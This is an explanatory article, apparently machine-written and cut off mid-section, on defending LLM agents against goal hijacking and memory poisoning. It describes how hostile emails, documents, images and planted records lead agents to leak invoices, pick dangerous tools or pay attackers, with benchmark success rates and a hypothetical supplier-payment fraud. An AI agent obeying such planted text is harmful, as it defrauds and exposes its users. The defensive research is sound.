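# Defending LLM agents against goal hijacking and memory poisoning with intent classifiers and cross-model voting

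## How an agent's goals and memory can be corrupted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it is given. An agent is an LLM run in a loop. Software gives the model inputs, carries out its tool calls (such as searching an inbox, querying a database or sending an email) and returns the results. Many agents also have a memory store, which keeps records between sessions and supplies them to later prompts. Developers build such agents for programming, office workflows and personal assistance, where remembering earlier work makes an agent more useful over time.

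An agent reads text that its owner did not write, and whoever wrote it can influence what the agent does. In goal hijacking, hostile content makes the agent pursue an aim other than the one its user or operator set. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions in the agent's memory store to steer its later behaviour. An intent classifier is a rule set or model that labels an input or proposed action by its purpose, then allows, blocks or escalates it, to stop actions that depart from what the user wants. A cross-model majority vote puts the same item, such as a stored record, to several models and takes the answer that more than half of them give, so a falsehood that misleads one model may still be outvoted.

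In a hypothetical example of both attacks, a company's accounts department runs an assistant that reads incoming mail, remembers suppliers' details and prepares payments for an employee to release. Anyone who knows the department's address can send the assistant text.

### The agent loop

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from a supplier, Halden Paper. Before the model produces anything, the software assembles its input into one text. This starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on the assistant's role, tools and payment limits. Any stored records that look relevant come next, followed by the request. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, writes the retrieval of these records as $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the user's prompt in session $t$, $M_{t-1}$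 is the state of the memory after the previous session, $\rho$ is the memory system's search method, and $c_t$ is the text it returns.

The model then produces its first action, perhaps a search of the inbox for the invoice. The software runs the search and adds the text of the emails it finds to the model's input. The model uses this longer input to produce its next action, such as opening an attachment, looking up Halden's account number, or filling in the payment form. Every tool result becomes part of the input that determines the next action. The loop ends when the model writes a reply instead of calling another tool, and the number of steps is not fixed in advance.

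By now the input contains text from the operator, the employee, the assistant's own earlier sessions and whoever sent the emails. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting weaknesses. Because the sequence has no structural division between instructions and data, the model can follow a sentence in an email that resembles an instruction. The model also can't reliably determine which source a passage came from once several sources share the same context.

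A model may follow instructions that appear in the data it processes because of how it was trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next word and then tune it to follow instructions, as *StruQ* (2024) explains. The paper's example is a program that screens job applications by giving the model each résumé along with the job's requirements. If an applicant writes an order into the résumé, the model may carry it out instead of screening the application.

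Conventional software avoids the problem by keeping code apart from data. Developers of agents try to imitate this with delimiters around outside text, role labels and written warnings to the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. They fall short because a label marking an external email is itself more text in the same sequence. Training can make a model follow such labels more often, but the survey still lists making them effective among the open research problems.

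Security researchers call exploiting this gap prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile instructions as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions sit in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the indirect form when people usually assumed that the user prompts the model directly, and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion engines. The indirect form matters more for the payments assistant, because few outsiders can prompt it directly but any of them can send it text to read.

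*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) treats the prompt as trusted because the system's designer wrote it, and treats retrieved documents, tool results and web pages as untrusted. Memory blurs this distinction because a stored record may come from an untrusted email and be retrieved weeks later alongside the trusted prompt.

### What an agent remembers

When a session ends, its input is lost unless the software saves something from it. Dash and colleagues distinguish three types of long-term memory. Factual memory holds preferences, policies and details such as Halden's account number. Experience memory records past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds step-by-step routines that the agent loads when a task matches. Many agents also use summaries of sessions that exceeded the model's input limit, and a document index, which is a set of files that software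 searches for passages to add to the prompt. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target because a wrong procedure dictates the agent's steps, while a wrong fact corrupts an answer or a field in a form.

Records of all these types go through a cycle of being written, retrieved and used. Dash and colleagues describe four ways a write can begin. The input may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. The system prompt may contain a standing policy to save relevant or important information, which leaves the model to judge what qualifies. The software may summarize a session when it nears the input limit or ends. Or the agent may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable routine. Only the first way requires an explicit request to store something, so the contents of an email can end up in memory even if neither the employee nor the sender asked for that.

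The stored version often differs from the original. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory modules may summarise, compress, filter or rewrite content before saving it. This can remove wording that might have revealed an attack while preserving its meaning. Yang and colleagues allow for this in their benchmark by having an LLM judge look for exact copies, reworded versions and fragments of the planted text, and counting any of these as a successful insertion.

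When a later request arrives, a retriever searches the store by similarity of meaning, by keywords or along the links of a graph, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Dash and colleagues argue that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from, and retrieve entries without checking. The retrieved entry then shapes the model's plan and its tool calls. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a sufficiently prominent memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. The survey's own scheme has six phases, because it treats storage separately from writing and adds the sharing of memories between agents and the removal of bad ones.

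### A hijack and a poisoning

An attacker could hijack the payments assistant by sending the accounts address what looks like a routine query about a late invoice. The email also contains text that a human reader would overlook and that gives the assistant a new task. When an employee asks for a summary of the weekend's supplier mail, the assistant opens the thread and the attacker's text enters the model's input as a tool result. The model then forwards a batch of earlier invoices to an outside address, and may well give the employee the summary too.

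Widely used products have had this weakness. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. When a user asks for a summary of an email thread, an instruction hidden in the thread makes the assistant send earlier emails and attachments outside the organisation instead. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the assistant sends the data using the user's own permissions.

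In the poisoning, the attacker poses as Halden Paper and mentions in an ordinary email that the firm has changed banks. The email gives the new account number but contains no instruction to the assistant. The operator's system prompt includes a rule to keep suppliers' details current, so the assistant saves the number. Five weeks later a genuine invoice arrives and the employee asks the assistant to pay it. The retriever supplies the saved record, and the model fills in the payment form with the attacker's account. The employee who releases the money sees the right supplier, the right amount and a real invoice.

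Human approval gives limited protection here if the approver relies on the agent's own account of the facts. Sotiropoulos sketches a scenario in which a poisoned memory entry influences a copilot's policy check on a supplier payment. The copilot reports to a finance operator that the payment has met policy, and the operator approves the fraudulent payment.

Prompt injection and memory poisoning differ most in how long they last. Dash and colleagues note that injected text must be in the active context each time it has an effect, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely presents forwarding outgoing invoices to a certain address as the user's own preference. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has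 left its context.

The two attacks also leave different traces. After the Monday hijack, the log of a single session contains both the attacker's text and the forwarded invoices, so an investigator can connect them. In the Halden case, the first session contains a plausible email and a routine update to a record, and the session five weeks later contains a payment that the employee did request. Lin and colleagues conclude that detection confined to a single turn cannot observe both the start and the end of such an attack. They add that many slightly biased records can together make an agent drift, even though none of them would trigger a conventional safety classifier alone.

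Researchers differ on how far memory poisoning is a separate problem from prompt injection. Yang and colleagues present it as indirect prompt injection that memory amplifies, which fits the invoice-forwarding example, where the attacker plants an instruction. Dash and colleagues argue that defences against prompt injection leave gaps because some poisoning contains no instruction to detect, which fits Halden's false account number. A filter that looks for commands may catch a planted instruction, but it would miss a false fact. Checking whether the payment matches the employee's request wouldn't catch the false account number either, because the payment would match.

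### The two threats in OWASP's list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, crediting more than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The list includes goal hijacking as ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, and memory poisoning under ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. The other eight entries cover tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, the supply chain, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, people's excessive trust in agents, and rogue agents. Some of Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026 still use draft titles, such as Agent Behavior Hijack for ASI01.

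*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that announced the list, links EchoLeak to ASI01 and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini assistant to ASI06. According to Sotiropoulos, crafted text entered Gemini's long-term memory and was still causing wrong answers and attacker-influenced behaviour weeks later. ASI06 is broader than memory poisoning as the term is used here, because it also covers the short-term context of a single session. A vendor who claims to cover ASI06 may therefore be protecting something other than the memory store.

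An agent's memory can be poisoned during ordinary development work. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes a vulnerability that the author's team at Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and named MemoryTrap. A developer copied a code repository and accepted the agent's offer to install missing software packages. The malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, where it could influence behaviour in other projects and after a reboot. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The author considers this the right fix for this path, and doubts that other agents treat their stored context any more carefully.

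OWASP keeps a separate list of risks for LLM applications, which doesn't extend to models that have tools to call and memory between sessions. Prompt injection headed the edition of 4 August 2026, for the third year running according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight in the ranking and a set of 6,639 real incidents the other 25%, and that few recorded incidents involved prompt injection. OWASP suggests that organisations work so hard to block it that few successful attacks reach the public databases. That may be right, but there would also be few records if victims failed to notice or report the attacks, and an accounts department could easily mistake the Halden payment for a clerical error. Help Net Security's *Prompt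 injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises another OWASP report, which connects prompt injection with six of the ten agentic risks.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Three rates recur in tests of defences. The detection rate is the share of hostile items that a defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Suppose the company tests a classifier on 1,050 mails, with these invented results:

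| Mails | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 45/50, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. The table does not give the attack success rate, because that depends on what the agent does with the mails that get through. If the software withholds every mail the classifier flags, and three of the five it missed lead the assistant to prepare a payment to the attacker, that rate is 3/50, or 6%. To measure the classifier's contribution, the company also has to run the same 50 mails without it. If 20 of them succeed, the classifier has cut the rate from 40% to 6%. If only four succeed, the model itself provided most of the protection.

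For memory poisoning, the "stated goal" needs a careful definition. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful when the memory store contains the attacker's target text or an equivalent paraphrase. By that definition, the Halden attack succeeds on the first day, whether or not the company ever pays. Yang and colleagues describe the standard attack success rate as measuring whether the attack works in the session where the agent encounters the hostile text. They add two measures for later sessions. Behavioural reach is the share of test runs in which the attacker's objective is achieved in at least one later session. Task-level behavioural reach is the share of all later sessions in which it is achieved.

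Suppose ten runs each have 20 sessions after the planted mail, and a payment to the attacker appears in 12 of those 200 sessions, spread over four runs. Behavioural reach is then 4/10, or 40%, and task-level behavioural reach is 12/200, or 6%. The standard attack success rate could still be zero, because the assistant may not have prepared a payment in the session in which it read the mail.

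## Listing where hostile text can enter, be stored and act

The Halden fraud took four steps. An email brought in a false account number, a standing rule saved it, a search retrieved it five weeks later, and the payment form used it. To protect its assistant, a company should start by listing every place where one of these steps can happen. Security engineers call this list a threat inventory. The company can use it to decide which inputs and actions an intent classifier has to check, and which stored records are important enough for cross-model voting.

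### The four lists

The inventory lists the sources of outside text, the paths that write to memory, the rules for retrieving from it, and the tools that can do harm.

Outside text is anything that neither the operator nor the employee wrote. For the payments assistant, the obvious source is mail, including attachments and older messages quoted in a thread. Less obviously, a lookup in the company's own database can return text that a supplier wrote, if suppliers can edit their profiles in the purchasing portal. An employee can also bring in outside text by pasting it or by clicking a link that opens the assistant with a request already typed in. The benchmark by Dash and colleagues places hostile text in seven kinds of task, including ones that involve calendars, chat messages and script output, and a company could use those seven as a first checklist.

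A memory write can begin with any of the four triggers described earlier: an explicit request, a standing policy, an automatic summary or a saved routine. The company should also record which program does the writing. In some products the model saves a memory by calling a tool, while in others a separate program, called a memory manager, reads the conversation and selects what to keep. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, point out that a manager may run on its own schedule, so a defence that runs during the conversation can't stop the write.

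An outsider can influence when an agent writes to memory as well as what it writes. Dash and colleagues note that long inputs bring a session to its length limit sooner, so a sender can make the agent more likely to summarize the session while the hostile text is still in the input. They also warn that an agent that keeps refining its saved routines treats every step that ran without an error as sound, and may build later versions of a routine around a hostile step.

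Pulipaka and colleagues tested three retrieval rules: a search that returns the few records closest in meaning to the request, a separate model that picks the relevant records, and a design that puts every memory into the model's input. The company should write down which rule applies to each kind of record and how many records each search returns.

The list of tools should include those that seem harmless. A tool for sending mail can leak invoices. A tool that updates a supplier's record also writes to memory, so it belongs on two lists. It helps to note beside each tool whether anyone can undo its effect. The employee can correct a payment form until the payment is sent, but nobody can recall a forwarded invoice.

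For the payments assistant, the inventory might look like this:

| List | Entry | Who can influence it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Mail bodies and quoted threads | Anyone who knows the address | A new task, or a false fact to store |
| Outside text | Attachments, including scanned invoices | Anyone who knows the address | Hostile content that the employee never inspects |
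| Outside text | Supplier profiles in the purchasing portal | Any supplier with a login | Hostile text that looks like company data |
| Outside text | Text the employee pastes or opens from a link | Whoever wrote the text or the link | Hostile text that carries the employee's authority |
| Write path | The employee's request to remember something | The employee, and any sender whose text the model mistakes for the employee's | A lasting false preference |
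| Write path | Standing rule to keep suppliers' details current | Any sender | A false account number |
| Write path | Summary of a long session | Every source in that session | A false claim without its original context |
| Write path | Routine saved after a finished task | Every source in that task | A hostile step in each later run |
| Write path | Direct edits to the database | Administrators, the memory vendor, an intruder | Any false record |
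| Retrieval rule | Search by supplier's name | Anyone whose text the store holds under that name | The false record appears when an invoice arrives |
| Retrieval rule | Preferences loaded in every session | Anyone who gets a preference stored | Effects on unrelated tasks |
| Retrieval rule | Routines that match the current task | Anyone who influenced the routine | The agent follows the hostile step |
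| Tool | Send or forward mail | Any text in the model's input | Invoices leave the company for good |
| Tool | Fill in the payment form | Any text in the model's input | A payment to the wrong account, if the employee releases it |
| Tool | Update a supplier's record | Any text in the model's input | A new false memory |

These rows become useful when the company joins them into routes. The Halden fraud starts in a mail body, passes through the rule on suppliers' details and the search by name, and ends at the payment form. The Monday hijack goes straight from a mail body to the forwarding tool without touching memory. The company could sensibly start with the routes that begin with text any stranger can send and end in an action nobody can undo.

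An attacker's routes depend on their access, and researchers have tested three levels: writing directly to the memory store, using the agent as an ordinary user, and controlling a document that the agent will read. Anyone with an email address can control a document that the payments assistant reads, but the other two levels normally require an insider or a stolen login. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which level the researchers assumed.

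### Writing directly to the store

An attacker with direct access to an agent's memory can add records without persuading the model to save anything. In the accounts department, this could be a database administrator, an employee of the firm that hosts the memory service, or an intruder with either one's password. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) explains that AgentPoison, an earlier attack, assumes such access. AgentPoison plants records that the agent will retrieve when a later request contains a chosen phrase, called a trigger.

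Wang and colleagues tested AgentPoison without direct access to the memory store, delivering its records through conversation instead. They tried it on a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent. When the store kept conversations word for word, the attack succeeded in 43% to 72% of test requests, depending on the agent. It succeeded in 0% to 31% with three memory systems that extract facts and rewrite them before saving (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0). These systems often dropped the trigger as noise, reworded it, or stored it in a different record from the false content. AgentPoison's results with direct access therefore don't reliably predict what a stranger could do by email.

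Direct access also lets an attacker plant several records that support each other. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to change which tool an agent chooses. Each scenario gives the agent two genuine tools, for example one that inspects a failing process and one that shuts the server down, and the safe choice is to inspect first. The attack plants three records among 300 harmless ones. They read like a technical fact, a report of a past incident and a company policy, and none orders the agent to use the dangerous tool.

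Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, using three benchmarks and 200 tasks in each scenario. The agents chose the dangerous tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. In the payments assistant, similar records might lead the model to prepare a payment immediately when it should have queued a change of bank details for a phone check. The company installed both tools itself, so a review of the tool list would find nothing wrong.

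Giving all three records the same style cut the attack's success rate on one benchmark from 78.6% to 59.4%. Zhang and colleagues think that a statistic, an incident and a policy look like independent evidence when they support the same conclusion. This is a problem for defences such as A-MemGuard that judge a memory by comparing it with related ones, because the attacker can supply the related ones too.

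The researchers also tried three checks on the planted records. The attack still succeeded in 65.8% of tasks with a filter for unnatural wording, 69.8% with a trained classifier, and 54.9% with a separate LLM that audited the store for suspicious entries. The audit had few signs to detect because each record was fluent and plausible for the kind of store it was in.

MemMorph depends less on database access than its main experiment suggests. When the researchers delivered the same records through conversation, so that Mem0 processed them before saving, success on that benchmark fell only from 78.6% to 71.4%. They assumed that the attacker knows the instructions the memory system gives its model, which is realistic for open-source frameworks but less so for proprietary ones. They also tested only single tool choices, and in a longer task a later step or a human reviewer might correct a wrong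 choice.

### Using the agent as an ordinary user

An ordinary user can type requests but can't open the database. This user can harm others when several people share one memory store, because what the agent learns from one person shapes its answers to another. The payments assistant has this weakness if the whole accounts department shares its supplier records. A dishonest colleague, or anyone with a colleague's login, could exploit it.

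MINJA, another earlier attack, works at this level. The attacker's requests contain plausible reasoning that leads the agent to create and store the harmful record itself. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report that MINJA's developers claimed to get records stored in over 95% of attempts and to succeed in over 70% on most datasets. Sunil's team objected that these tests mostly used stores with few earlier memories, and repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records.

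Hospital staff share this agent's memory. The attacker tries to make it return one patient's data when a colleague asks about another patient. Sunil and colleagues wrote 50 versions of the hostile request and tested each on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They began with an empty store. In the more realistic setting, the store held six genuine records, two of them about the patient under attack. They also varied how many records the agent retrieved for each question. The attack success rates were:

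| Store | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records were enough to defeat most of the attacks when the agent retrieved only three records. The agent ranked records by how few single-character changes would turn them into the new question. The planted records mentioned a second patient as well as the one in the question, so they matched the question less closely than genuine records about that patient and often missed the top three. When the agent retrieved more records, the planted ones were included again. Developers may increase the number of retrieved records to give the agent more context, which would also help the attacker.

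Sunil and colleagues infer that a working hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way. That seems too confident, because they tested a single pair of patients, and the protection came from genuine records about the same patient, which a large store may or may not contain. The payments assistant might hold thousands of records but only one about a supplier it added last week. The 0% result for Llama is also less reassuring than it looks, because that agent still stored almost all the planted text. The text had no effect when the agent retrieved three records, but the attack succeeded in 27% of cases when it retrieved ten.

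The same researchers tried giving each new memory a trust score before saving it, with one model acting as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the guard rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each the highest possible score, although 54 of the 82 were poisoned. The scores in effect measured the model's confidence, which was high even for well-written falsehoods.

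A large memory store offers less protection against an attacker who designs a record to be retrieved. Wang and colleagues built MemPoison to get past the extraction and rewriting that defeated AgentPoison. (A benchmark published in July 2026 has the same name.) The planted text links the trigger to the false content in a single statement, so the memory system tends to save them as one record. The trigger resembles a name because models usually keep names unchanged when they reword text. The researchers then use a program to adjust the trigger until texts containing it sit close together, and away from ordinary records, in the numerical space that the search uses.

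Each of the three test agents started with 2,000 harmless memories, and the attacker added one record in one turn of conversation. Requests containing the trigger then produced the attacker's answer in 77% to 95% of cases, depending on the agent and memory system. The attack also worked on newer models, succeeding 85% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 88% on Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers increased the harmless records from 1,000 to 7,000, the agent still retrieved the planted one more than 95% of the time. MemMorph's success rate did fall as its store grew, to 43.1% at 2,000 records, so a larger store can help, but a company shouldn't count on it.

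MemPoison works only if the trigger appears in a later request. The attacker can pick wording that the victim is likely to use, or put the trigger in another document that the agent will read, such as a later invoice. Until then the agent behaves normally. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within four percentage points of an unpoisoned agent's, so routine quality checks probably wouldn't reveal the attack.

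One of Wang and colleagues' comparison tests is closer to the Halden case than MemPoison is. They gave the agents the false content in normal conversation, without a trigger. The three memory systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts, but it never affected the test requests, because those were about other things and the search didn't return it. In the accounts department, the employee's request would be about the supplier named in the false record. Selective storage kept out odd strings and disconnected text but did little to keep out a plain false statement.

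Ordinary users can also poison memory with pictures. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) tested shopping, interior design and travel agents that remember photos their users upload. The attacker changes an image so slightly that people don't notice, but the software that converts images to numbers places it near a concept the attacker chose. When a later request involves that concept, the agent retrieves the image and plans around it. Across 1,000 simulated sessions, 85.1% of final recommendations matched the attacker's goal. After discounting cases where the product might have suited the request anyway, Qian attributed 82.3% to the planted image.

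Text filters are a poor defence here because the image contains no hostile text. An input filter lowered the rate only from 85.1% to 74.2%. Tracking where each image came from lowered it only to 82.4%, because a real user had uploaded the image in the normal way. Qian's own defence lowered it to 9.7%. It cleans each image before storing it, and at request time it repeats the planning without each retrieved memory to see whether the plan changes. The full version added about 6.5 seconds per request. All these tests took place in a mock shop. For the payments assistant, the risk depends on whether the memory store keeps scanned invoices and logos as images or keeps only the extracted text, and the inventory should record which.

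### Controlling a document the agent will read

Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker with the same access as anyone who emails the payments assistant. The attacker can't see the model's internal settings, the system prompt or the memory store, and takes no part in later conversations. They can only add text to a document that the user gives the assistant, hoping that the assistant will store a false memory about the user. The researchers named this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory lies unused until a later request calls for it.

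The researchers paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and computer code, with false memories to plant. Of the 700 pairs, 500 were meant to change how the assistant converses, for example by inventing a preference or belief of the user's, and 200 were meant to change its actions, such as how it uses its tools. An automated search, in which one model proposed hostile wording and another criticised it, produced a reusable text that could plant many different memories.

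As MemoryDojo also does, the researchers followed a planted memory into later sessions, but they measured each stage separately. They checked whether the system stored the memory, whether it retrieved the memory in a new session, and whether the retrieved memory changed what the assistant did. An LLM judge decided whether a stored memory had the attacker's intended meaning. The results, in percent, were:

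| Model | Stored through the model's own memory tool, behaviour goals | Stored through the model's own memory tool, action goals | Stored by a separate manager, action goals | Used once retrieved, action goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 89 |
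| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 80 |

The often-quoted 99.8% is the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored false memories about behaviour when it controlled its own memory tool. It doesn't measure whether the model later retrieved or used them. The columns on action goals are more relevant to an assistant that prepares payments. In those columns, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% with its own tool and 46.5% with a separate manager. The figures for use come from later requests on a subject related to the planted memory.

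The system retrieved an action memory in 94% to 98% of cases when a later request concerned the same subject, compared with 13% to 18% when the request was unrelated. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a poisoned memory works best when it resembles useful background, such as a preference or a workflow rule, because the model can follow it and still appear to do what the user asked. A supplier's bank details fit this description because the model needs an account number to finish a payment.

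The researchers also ran the stages together, with one planted memory, a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve, and a later request on the same subject. Depending on the model, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for behaviour and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. These rates are closer to what a company needs to estimate risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the action memories and often refused openly, while other models that resisted an attack tended to ignore it without comment.

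The software around the model also affects its storage rate. GPT-5.5's rate dropped when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with the kinds of set-up used for Claude and Gemini. The set-ups differ in how they present documents, how they describe the memory tool and where they mark text as untrusted. A buyer therefore can't judge a product's exposure from its model alone.

A low rate can also reflect a weak attack. An earlier method, which disguised the false memory as a user's review, got only 4.2% of behaviour memories into GPT-5.5's store, compared with 99.8% for the new text. A low rate against a defence can have the same cause. After the researchers tuned the system prompt to make Kimi K2.6 refuse memories from outside documents, the storage rate for behaviour goals was 6.2%. When they made the attack adaptive by rerunning their search against the tuned prompt, the rate rose to 64.6%.

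They also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of three products. The target memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had picked only attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the counts show that real products are vulnerable, but not how often a new attempt would work. This selection explains how Claude could fail 24 times out of 25 on the website and still have the lowest rates in the table.

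Dash and colleagues gave their attacker the same limited access and compared two whole agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Across 3,240 test cases, hostile content reached the memory store in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. Once stored, it influenced a later session in 17.40% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES.

The researchers trace the gap to how freely each system writes and retrieves memories. HERMES is more permissive about what it saves, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile input easily reaches. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned record is present even when the task doesn't call for it. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model decides to call a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an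 agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

The difference was largest for false statements that contain no instruction, as in the Halden email. HERMES stored them in 64.50% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.33%. Of those stored, 42.12% influenced a later session on HERMES and 5.93% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all such statements that influenced a later session, about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw. The same email could therefore be a serious threat to HERMES but a minor one to OpenClaw.

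The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the write policy from that of the retrieval rule. The experiment also used only one model, and it gave the agent hostile text from mail, chat and web pages in a block labelled as external data, whereas real mail would arrive as a tool result. The conclusion is still plausible, because Sunil and colleagues saw the same effect when they changed only the number of records their agent retrieved. For the payments assistant, each standing rule to save and each rule that loads memory automatically should have its own row in the inventory, with the reason for the rule.

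### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence of people planting memories in real assistants comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A click opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request includes both a prompt for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Website owners can easily add such a button with free software.

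This route doesn't fit neatly into the three levels of access, because the attacker controls only a web page or a link, but the hostile text enters through the box where the user types. Software that trusts the user's typing and distrusts documents would trust this text. In the payments inventory, it belongs in the row for text that an employee pastes or opens from a link, which is why that row lists the writer of the link as the person with influence.

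Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't say how many succeeded. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in its own Copilot. A planted preference could still do real damage in accounts work. If an employee asked the assistant which invoicing service or lender to use, a stored instruction to favour one company would bias the answer, and the employee would probably not connect that bias with a button clicked weeks earlier.

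Cisco reports that MemoryTrap, the Claude Code vulnerability described earlier, led the agent to give its user insecure guidance. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco explains that one poisoned memory could also spread to other users and to subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. If the payments assistant passes work to subagents or shares its memory with a purchasing assistant, the inventory needs a row for each of those connections.

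Anthropic's fix dealt with user memories. OWASP's account lists other things that agents may trust by default: summaries, retrieved context, local files and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). Most of these don't look like a memory store, and a company that lists only its database of supplier records would miss them.

There is little public evidence of criminals using memory poisoning. Microsoft found that every case in its February 2026 study came from a real business and none from "hackers or scammers". A security team discovered MemoryTrap, and Cisco reported it to Anthropic. The further cases that Dash and colleagues cite, involving Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock, were also demonstrations by security researchers.

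Microsoft's method couldn't have found a case like Halden's, though. Its researchers looked for links containing a ready-made request with words such as "remember", and the Halden email contains only a false statement about a bank account. Fraudsters have sent emails like that to human clerks for years. If a fraudster sends one to a company with a payments assistant, it may poison the assistant's memory even if the fraudster doesn't know the assistant exists.

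## Building a classifier that checks actions against the user's intent

Once the inventory is done, the company can decide what to check on each route. Developers use "intent classification" for three different tests, and a product that performs one may not perform the others. An injection check tests whether a piece of text contains an instruction aimed at the agent. A danger check tests whether a proposed action is of a harmful kind, such as a deletion or a payment. A request check tests whether the action serves what the user asked for.

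### Three checks on the same payment

An injection check needs only the text, so it can run on an email before the agent reads it. But without the employee's request, it can't determine whether an instruction conflicts with the task, and it misses plain false statements like the one in the Halden email.

A danger check needs the name of the tool, the values the agent would pass to it, and a list of what the company considers risky. The attacker's wording doesn't affect the check, but the check can't distinguish a payment the employee requested from one an attacker requested.

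A request check needs a reliable copy of the request and the proposed action, and usually the agent's earlier steps. It does not verify the facts in the action. If an attacker wrote the request itself, as with the pre-filled summary links that Microsoft found, the check will approve any action that matches it.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from Halden Paper, and the assistant proposes a payment to Halden's genuine account. In another session the employee asks only for a summary of the weekend's mail. Hidden text in one email tells the assistant to settle an overdue bill, and it proposes a payment to a stranger. The table adds the poisoned Halden payment and gives the verdicts of checks that make no mistakes:

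| Proposed payment | Injection check | Danger check | Request check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, genuine account | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Hijacked during a mail summary | Flag the email | Flag | Flag |
| Requested, account number from a poisoned memory | Pass | Flag | Pass |

The danger check flags every payment, so on its own it would send them all to a person. The injection check catches the hijack only if it detects the hidden text, and a crude one might also flag a genuine invoice that asks for payment within 14 days. The request check catches the hijack without reading the email, because the employee asked for a summary, which doesn't involve paying anyone. This would be harder if the employee had asked the assistant to pay all the month's invoices and the hidden text had added one more. None of the checks distinguishes the genuine Halden payment from the poisoned one.

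### Recording the user's task

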